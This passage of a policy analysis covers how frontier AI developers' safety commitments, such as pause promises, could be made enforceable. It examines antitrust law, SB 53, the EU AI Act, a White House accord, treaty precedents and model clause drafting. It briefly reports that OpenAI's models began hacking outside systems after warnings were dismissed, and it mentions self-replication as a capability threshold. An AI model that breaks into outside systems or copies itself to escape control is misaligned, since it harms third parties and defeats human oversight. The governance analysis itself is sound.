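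Companies may have more freedom than this debate suggests. Miller writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes offer some protection without a waiver. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior American official has said enforcers need to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them. A company that wants an answer could send the department a draft.

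### Contracts, customers and investors

A lawful promise is of limited use if nobody can enforce it. A company that publishes a safety policy has usually not made a contract, since nobody has given it anything in return. Alder and Birch would make one by exchanging promises, but a court that found their agreement illegal would also refuse to enforce it. Alder could avoid this problem by making its promise to somebody other than a rival, such as a large customer or an insurer. The customer would then have to show what it had lost when Alder broke its promise, which would be hard if the danger never materialised.

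Consumer-protection law covers some false promises. The FTC can act against a company that deceives consumers about something that matters to them, and states have similar laws. If Alder claims that an outside auditor tests all its models when it has no auditor, a regulator has a fairly simple case. The case is much weaker if Alder sincerely promised to pause and later announced that it had changed its mind.

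The FTC has also sometimes objected when companies changed their promises. In 2004 it accused Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, of loosening its privacy policy and applying the new terms to data it had collected under the old ones. Gateway's customers had handed over their data relying on the old promise, but few people could show that they had given an AI company anything because of its promise to pause.

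Investors can sue over statements that mislead them, so a company preparing to sell shares has to be careful about what it says. But a pause is likely to cost investors money, so they have little reason to complain when a company fails to pause. They would mostly sue if the failure became public and the shares fell. A company can also protect itself by disclosing the danger, because investors who had read the warning would struggle to claim they were promised a safe company. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

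### Laws that enforce a framework the company can rewrite

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. Signatories of the EU's code of practice have similar obligations. Gallagher says these laws add consequences for violations but leave companies to write the rules and check their own compliance.

If Alder expects its August model to trigger a pause, it can delete the pause requirement from its framework in July. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires a large developer that makes a material change to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Alder therefore doesn't have to give notice before the change takes effect, and the public may not learn of it until weeks afterward. Releasing the model in August would then comply with the framework, and Alder would violate the law only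 if it released the model without changing the text first.

The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher found this much less detailed than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic kept its more detailed promises in the voluntary document. An auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed the compliance framework would probably find that it had, but would learn little from the result.

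SB 53 is more useful against dishonesty. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they are following their frameworks. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If Alder publicly claimed it no longer had a lead while its internal forecasts showed a lead of six months, California could challenge the claim. Such a challenge would resemble the good-faith review that international courts have applied to states, but it would cover only a company's public statements.

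The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines than SB 53. OpenAI was reportedly seeking funding in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so the maximum fine under SB 53 would be like a 7-cent fine for a household worth $100,000. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for providers of general-purpose models, or $600 million for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion. It also requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce their risks, and a company cannot escape that duty by editing its own framework. The EU would not necessarily order a pause, however, since a company can argue that other safeguards are enough.

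Gallagher prefers the model used in financial accounting, where an independent board writes the standards under a federal regulator's supervision and companies cannot edit them. She also cites the AI policy writer Dean Ball, who considers SB 53's lack of detailed rules a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators. He may be right about detailed technical standards, but a legislature can forbid a company from changing its own test a week before the results are due without knowing how to test a model.

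### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. According to the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of controls:

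1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensures that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

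The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They set no deadline for any of the four layers and did not make their commitments conditional on what the others do. A rival's carelessness therefore does not release any company from the accord, though it can release Anthropic from its duty under Appendix A to match competitors. But the accord does not require anyone to slow down, so a company could set up all four layers and still develop AI as fast as before.

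The layers also depend on whether executives heed warnings. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team that can only warn would not have prevented that.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though it mentions that laws might eventually follow. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". Nobody could sue a signatory for breaking the accord if it never hired an outside auditor, but consumer-protection law or SB 53 might apply if it falsely claimed to have one.

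The president's support does not protect the regular meetings from competition law either. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by showing that officials had known of and tolerated it. Meetings about auditing are probably safe, but if the companies began to discuss release dates, they would need more legal protection than a White House invitation provides.

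### When a public promise binds a state

The International Court of Justice has held that a state can legally bind itself by a public statement, without a treaty. France refused to take part in the case that Australia and New Zealand brought over its atmospheric nuclear tests. In 1974 the French president and ministers said in press interviews and official messages that future tests would take place underground.

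That December the court ruled that these statements bound France and that it therefore had nothing left to decide. Ramsden, in *Not a Moot Point*, explains that the judges asked only whether France had intended to be bound. Its promise could be binding without anything given in return and without any other state accepting or answering it. Australia and New Zealand objected that the statements were ambiguous and conditional, but the court found them precise enough and presumed that France would honour them. It added that the two countries could return to court if France did not. The judges held France to what its ministers had told the press even though it had withdrawn its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction eleven months earlier.

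The court also refused to read into France's promise an arbitrary power to reconsider it. AI companies usually reserve that power expressly. OpenAI calls its framework a living document, and Anthropic says that its public goals are not hard commitments. Such wording, or a president's description of an accord as morally binding, would count against an intention to be bound under the court's test. Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely is closer to France's promise, because he speaks for the company and made the statement publicly. But Anthropic's promise depends on a belief that only Anthropic can report, whereas other countries could detect the practice that France promised to end.

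Some judges dissented in 1974, arguing that a promise gave Australia and New Zealand less security than a judgment that the tests were illegal. Their argument gained support in 1995, when France announced a new series of underground tests and New Zealand tried to return to the court. The judges turned New Zealand away because the earlier case had concerned tests in the atmosphere. France had kept its promise, which did not cover underground tests. Ramsden finds that in recent human rights cases the court has moved gradually and incompletely towards supervising states that offer such promises instead of simply trusting them.

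A binding one-sided promise would suit AI companies because it needs no agreement with a rival, and Section 1 applies only to agreements. A conditional version ("while Birch does the same") would be riskier, particularly if Birch published a matching promise on the same day. American law has no general rule like the court's. It normally enforces a promise only if somebody gave something for it or reasonably relied on it. A legislature could create such a rule for AI developers by letting a company file a safety promise with a regulator for a fixed term. SB 53 already makes a published framework enforceable, so California would mainly have to add the fixed term.

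## Drafting a reciprocal commitment whose exceptions do not empty it

A fixed term would stop a company from rewriting its promise just before a test, but it would also lock in any bad wording. The illustrative draft below uses hypothetical figures and three invented developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, who agree to limit the size of their training runs. Competition law would make such an agreement risky, so suppose a new law allows it.

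### Parties, start date and trigger

| Clause | Weak wording | Stronger wording |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | "Alder will do this if other leading developers do." | "The parties are Alder, Birch and Cedar. They will invite any developer that uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model to join on the same terms." |
| Start | "Alder will slow down once the others have." | "If all three sign by 14 February, the limit applies to all three from 1 March." |
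| Trigger | "No party will train a significantly larger model." | "No party will use more than 10²⁷ operations to train one model, counting every stage of training." |

If a promise depends on what "other leading developers" do, nobody knows whose conduct counts, and one careless company may release all the rest. Naming the parties solves this, but the list goes out of date when another developer catches up. The six signatories of the White House Accord would be an obvious first list, but one of them, Nvidia, mainly sells chips, and none is Chinese. Inviting newcomers helps only if they want to join, and Alder stays bound while it waits for their answer.

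A joint start avoids the waiting problem but gives the last company to sign a veto, which it may use to demand a higher limit. Alder and Birch could start without Cedar, but Cedar could then overtake them.

Alder must stay within the training limit, and exceeding it may release Birch, so outsiders must be able to check whether Alder has complied. If Alder has 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations (single calculations) a second, it would reach the limit in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. An auditor can calculate the total number of operations from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran, without seeing the model.

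The drawback of a computing limit is that computing is only a rough guide to danger. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes it as a first filter for finding risky models and notes disagreement about whether to count only pretraining or the later stages too. The draft's limit covers every stage, because otherwise Alder could stop pretraining just below the limit and put the rest of its computing into reinforcement learning.

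### Exceptions and the outside decision

| Clause | Weak wording | Stronger wording |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | "Except in extraordinary circumstances, including a rival's breach." | "There are two exceptions: (a) another party has broken the limit; (b) a developer outside the agreement has a more capable model than any party." |
| Decision | "If Alder determines that an exception applies." | "A panel of outside experts decides within 14 days. Until then, Alder keeps to the limit." |
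| Burden of proof | "Unless it is clear that no exception applies." | "Alder must show that the exception probably applies. A party that shuts out the auditor counts as having broken the limit." |
| Reasons | "Alder will be transparent about its decision." | "Alder publishes its claim on the day it makes it. The panel publishes its decision and reasons, leaving out only trade secrets and details that would help an attacker." |

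The word "including" in the weak list of exceptions lets Alder add more exceptions later. A closed list prevents this, but its drafters cannot foresee everything. If a war broke out and the list did not cover it, Alder would have to persuade the other parties to change the text or openly break its promise.

Waiting 14 days for the panel adds about 12 per cent to a 116-day training run, which is tolerable. The text must also specify what happens if the panel is late. If the exception then applied automatically, Alder could cause the delay by sending the panel too many documents, but if it failed automatically, Birch could defeat it by withholding evidence until the deadline passed. The exception should therefore fail unless another party caused the delay.

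The panel also costs money and adds another place where secrets can leak. Some researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues would leave routine tests to private auditors and give tests of a model's internals to public bodies with security clearances. A private firm could count Alder's chips, and a public institute could compare unreleased models.

The burden of proof is hardest on a company that is right but cannot prove it. Alder can get evidence about Birch, because Birch must admit the auditor. It has no such access to Elm, an invented developer outside the agreement, so even if Elm really is ahead, Alder may have only satellite pictures and rumours as evidence. A lower standard of proof for exception (b) would help Alder, but every company that wanted to escape its commitment would then use (b).

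Publishing its reasons can embarrass Alder and alert its rivals to a model they had not heard of. But a duty to publish reasons is still one of the easiest clauses to enforce. In Djibouti v. France, the only breach the International Court of Justice found was France's failure to give reasons.

### What an exception allows

| Clause | Weak wording | Stronger wording |
|---|---|---|
| Proportion | "Alder's obligations are suspended." | "Alder may exceed the limit by as much as the other developer has, in one training run." |
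| Floor | "Alder will maintain appropriate safeguards." | "No exception allows Alder to weaken its weapons filters, its protection of model weights or its monitoring of its own models." |
| Price | None | "Each party deposits $600 million before 1 March. A party that uses exception (b) forfeits $100 million a month. A party that breaks the limit forfeits its whole deposit." |

If Birch trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations, it is 20 per cent over the limit, and Alder may exceed the limit by 20 per cent once. Under the weak wording, the same breach would free Alder from everything it had promised. But a proportionate response only lets Alder catch up, and Birch keeps the head start it gained by moving first. The prospect of losing its deposit therefore has to deter Birch.

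The floor separates promises that are largely unrelated. If Birch trains a larger model, Alder may have a reason to train a larger one too, but not to help its users make weapons. But a floor can also preserve outdated safeguards. Anthropic has a reasonable solution for its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons. The specifics may change as long as the protections stay at least as robust. In the draft, the panel would judge whether a change met that standard.

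The price of using an exception matters most for exception (b), which is the easiest to claim on weak evidence. The price is hard to set because only Alder knows how much it gains by escaping the commitment in an ordinary month and in an emergency. A flat sum is also easier for a rich company to pay. The parties could instead set the price as a share of each company's spending on computing, but an auditor would then have to check that spending too.

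### Leaving the agreement

| Clause | Weak wording | Stronger wording |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | "Alder may update this policy at any time." | "A withdrawal or change takes effect after 180 days. If one party leaves, the others may leave on the same day." |
| Events under way | None | "The old terms still apply to any model already in training and to any claim already before the panel." |

If withdrawal required only 30 days' notice, Alder could give notice when it decided to build a larger model, spend the month preparing data and chips, and lose almost no time. A 180-day notice period would delay it by several months. That period is also longer than the 116 days that a training run at the limit takes, so any run Alder has begun when it gives notice will probably finish while the auditor still has access. The notice period should be extended if training runs grow longer.

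A company that regrets signing may be stuck for six months, most of a model generation. The parties should therefore draft the two exceptions more carefully than they would if leaving were easy.

Protecting events already under way closes the gap that Penny found in Canada's declaration. This creates some extra work for Alder, which may have to follow one set of rules for a model in training and another for the next model.

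### Anthropic's first scenario, rewritten

Under the first row of Anthropic's Appendix A, the duty to delay can end as soon as Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead. This version replaces the belief with a measurement:

1. An outside evaluator with access to Anthropic's unreleased models decides whether Anthropic has a highly capable model or will have one within 90 days.
2. If so, the evaluator measures Anthropic's lead over its closest competitor in months, using tests that it chose in advance.
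3. If the lead is at least two months, Anthropic will not release the model, use it to build better ones or train a larger one until the evaluator finds its safety argument strong.
4. If the evaluator cannot tell whether the lead is at least two months, the duty applies for 60 days and then ends.
5. Anthropic may ask for a new measurement every 30 days. The evaluator answers within 14 days, and the duty continues until it does.
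6. Anthropic may use the model to stop a specific attack that is already under way. After 14 days, it needs the evaluator's agreement to continue.
7. Anthropic announces when the duty begins and ends, and the evaluator publishes its reasons.
8. The end of the duty does not allow Anthropic to weaken any existing safeguard.
9. Changes to these terms, or to who the evaluator is, take effect after 180 days and do not apply to models already in training.

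The evaluator could measure the lead by dividing the difference in test scores by the usual rate of progress. Let *A* be the score of Anthropic's best model, released or not, *B* the score of the best model a competitor has released, and *r* the number of points by which leading models improve each month. Competitors will also have better models that they have not released, so the evaluator subtracts an allowance of, say, one month:

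lead = (*A* − *B*) / *r* − 1.

If Anthropic scores 150, its closest competitor scores 145 and models gain one point a month, the lead is four months and the duty applies.

Only Anthropic would make this promise, so competition law is less of a problem than it is for Alder and Birch. Anthropic's policy already suggests that, in the near term, independent bodies might review developers' safety arguments and enforce high standards through voluntary arrangements. But the rewritten text would let an outsider hold back a product that might be worth billions, and no evaluator has that power now.

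The new wording would also be easier for Anthropic's own staff to enforce. They can already report breaches of the policy anonymously, but under the present text, an employee who suspected a breach would have to show what the company believed about its lead. Under the new wording, the employee would only have to show that a training run began before the evaluator had ended the delay. Anthropic also commissions an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it has followed its main procedures, and that reviewer could check the same dates.

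### Four cases

In each case, Anthropic is delaying a highly capable model because it is in the lead.

| Case | Present wording | Rewritten wording |
|---|---|---|
| Real emergency: hackers are shutting down hospitals, and the delayed model could find the flaw they are using | No exception, so Anthropic must hold the model back or change its policy, which it can do the same day | Anthropic may use the model against the attack at once |
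| Convenient emergency: a large customer threatens to leave, and there is a rumour that a rival has caught up | Anthropic may decide that its lead has gone, and need not announce it | The duty continues unless the evaluator finds that the lead is under two months |
| Careless outsider: Elm, which has almost no safeguards, is catching up | The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant | The duty ends when the measured lead falls below two months, but existing safeguards stay |
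| Disputed results: experts cannot agree on the size of the lead | Anthropic may choose the estimate it finds most convincing | The duty applies for 60 days and then ends |

The hospital case shows that an exception can be too narrow as well as too broad. The present text makes an exception only for a loss of lead, and an attack on hospitals does not change Anthropic's lead, so the exception would not apply. The rewrite handles this case better, but attacks on computer systems are constant, so Anthropic could claim one 14-day exception after another. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to treat a series of similar attacks as a single attack.

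Rewriting the exception makes the most difference when invoking it would be convenient, because a rumour does not change test scores. Anthropic could still request a new measurement just after a rival releases a model that happens to do well on the chosen tests. It might also try to replace an unhelpful evaluator, so the last clause covers the evaluator's identity.

The new text fails against Elm in two ways. Suppose that Elm's best released model is five months behind and Elm keeps up its pace while Anthropic waits. The present wording led to a three-month delay in the earlier example, but the rewrite subtracts a month for unreleased models, so the delay lasts only two. That one-month allowance may also be wrong. If Elm's secret model is three months ahead of its released one, Elm will draw level just as Anthropic's duty ends. No promise by Anthropic can make Elm install safeguards. Anthropic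 can only keep its own safeguards and publish the finding, which might alert a government.

Disputes over results will be common because the measurements are imprecise. If Anthropic scores 150 and its rival 146, the measured lead is three months. But if each score could be off by a point in either direction, the error in the difference is about 1.4 points, and the lead could be between 1.6 and 4.4 months. Under clause 4, Anthropic would have to wait 60 days. This would give it a reason to keep the results unclear until the time ran out, so any days on which it withholds data should not count toward the 60. The evaluator may also struggle to determine whether a model is highly capable at all, as METR did in July.

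Neither version would probably have stopped Anthropic in November 2026. According to Zinner, Anthropic stated in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, a few days before declaring that it had. Under the new text, that statement would have been enough for an evaluator to start measuring. But Anthropic's lead might well have been under two months after subtracting a month for its rivals' unreleased models. A better first scenario helps only when one company is clearly ahead, and a close race needs an agreement like the one between Alder, Birch and Cedar.

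### Conditions and exits in draft AI treaties

Proposed AI treaties mostly make duties depend on a model's size or danger instead of on what rivals do. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds for regulating models that ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Another draft would forbid development above an "unacceptable" level of risk until adequate safety measures exist. Risk is closer to what matters than the number of operations, but it is much harder to measure.

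The conditional AI safety treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose combines the two approaches. Above a computing threshold, developers would need audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, mostly government bodies that test models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. The treaty would therefore have an outside judge from the start, which Appendix A lacks. But an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so the United States and China would have to trust each other's results. When the proposal appeared in 2025, China had no official national institute, though five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

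The drafters also disagree about the burden of proof. Luca Righetti, a researcher in the review, wants tests that would convince policymakers a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause. Two others, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, think developers should have to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". They admit that developers cannot yet explain how their systems reach conclusions, so they would probably have to accept broader risk assessments.

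The strictest exit terms are in a draft agreement by the MIRI Technical Governance Team. The team is part of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence until it can be done safely. A state that leaves the agreement must spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large clusters of AI chips. If it then races to build superintelligence, the remaining members may impose sanctions, sabotage its computers or seize its hardware. They could do the same to a state that never joined.

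This removes most of the advantage of leaving, but it may also deter governments from signing. To attract them, the proposal offers access to the members' computing and help with the costs of monitoring. Companies can't seize each other's chips, but they could adopt milder exit terms. If Alder, Birch and Cedar shared safety research or computing, a company that left could lose its access at once while its own duties continued for 180 days.

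The team wants its agreement to be followed at least as well as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose exit clause is much looser. A state may leave that treaty on three months' notice if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and it must say what those events are. North Korea gave notice in 1993 and suspended it a day before it took effect. In 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served the rest of its notice. An AI agreement should therefore state that a company that suspends its notice must serve the full period if it later decides to leave.

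### Obsolete triggers

Anthropic's history supports the objection that precise triggers soon go out of date. Its first policy automatically required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without help. In October 2024 Anthropic made this ability a checkpoint for further tests instead, because it no longer thought the level of ability it had chosen required those safeguards. It also stopped fixing its tests in advance, since the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve each change. It now considers lists of specific safeguards for future models "overly rigid" and admits that its threshold for automated research has been difficult to put into practice.

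These are good reasons to revise triggers, but the company need not do it alone or just before a test. The panel could revise them on a fixed schedule, with each change applying only to models not yet in training. The revisions would have to be quite frequent. In one of Anthropic's examples, training methods become three times as efficient in a year, so a run at the same limit would achieve as much as one 1.2 times as large after two months and three times as large after a year. Miotti and Wasil would have states review the limit at least once a year, which looks too slow. Others in the review suggest every couple of months. The parties could also write the reduction into the text, lowering the limit by 24 per cent every three months to offset efficiency gains at that rate.

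Companies will also try to game a precise trigger, for example by making a smaller model more capable. A second trigger based on test scores would make this harder, but it would also cause more false alarms. If each trigger has a 5 per cent chance of going off wrongly, independently of the other, there is nearly a 10 per cent chance that at least one will. Anthropic suggests it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with lighter duties. A false alarm would then require a company to run a round of tests instead of pausing.

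### Will anyone sign?

The most serious objection to strict terms is probably that they may drive away a company the others need. GovAI's preference for honest limits over unkept promises supports this objection, but GovAI also worries that other developers will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Asking companies for less would be better than giving them looser exceptions. Suppose Alder can offer either a 12-month pause, with a 20 per cent chance of keeping it, or a three-month pause, with a 90 per cent chance. If a broken promise delays nothing, the long pause delays development by 2.4 months on average and the short one by 2.7. Birch is also more likely to match the short pause, because the chance that Alder escapes it is 10 per cent, which is below the one-third limit in the earlier example, compared with 80 per cent for the long pause.

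Companies accept exact terms when the duty is small. For example, an evaluator inside Anthropic can check the 14-day wait with a calendar. In a first agreement, Alder, Birch and Cedar could set a limit that none of them plans to reach for several months, and test the auditor and the panel before the limit restricts anyone.

If a company still refused, the others could drop the price first, because it is the hardest term to set. They could then let the panel publish an opinion instead of a binding decision. They should keep the published reasons, the notice period and the protection for events under way, which burden an honest company little and make a dishonest exit easier to detect. Only a law, such as the speed limits Amodei has proposed, could bind the holdout.

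### When the outsider is slow or wrong

The outside review in Anthropic's present policy allows 30 days for comments, which is a third of a three-month lead. The panel's 14 days are better but could still be too long. Under the MIRI team's draft, by contrast, inspectors could demand access within 24 hours, and a technical body could change the limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous. Such a change would last 30 days unless the members' council objected. The panel could give a provisional answer within three days and a final one within 14, but it would need to have staff inside the companies already, because it would miss both deadlines if it began looking for experts after a claim arrived.

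An outside panel will also make mistakes. Suppose that companies make 100 claims to an exception, of which 20 are genuine, and that the panel gets one in ten of each kind wrong. It will refuse two genuine claims and stop 72 of the 80 false ones. If the companies judged for themselves, all 100 would succeed. The panel is therefore better unless refusing a genuine claim does more than 36 times as much harm as allowing a false one.

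The panel is less useful if companies are honest. If 90 of the 100 claims were genuine, it would refuse nine genuine claims to stop nine false ones. But the panel also discourages false claims, so a high share of genuine ones may mean it is working. The parties could reduce the harm from its mistakes by letting a company that loses return with new evidence after 30 days, though that could still be too late for a company facing a real emergency.
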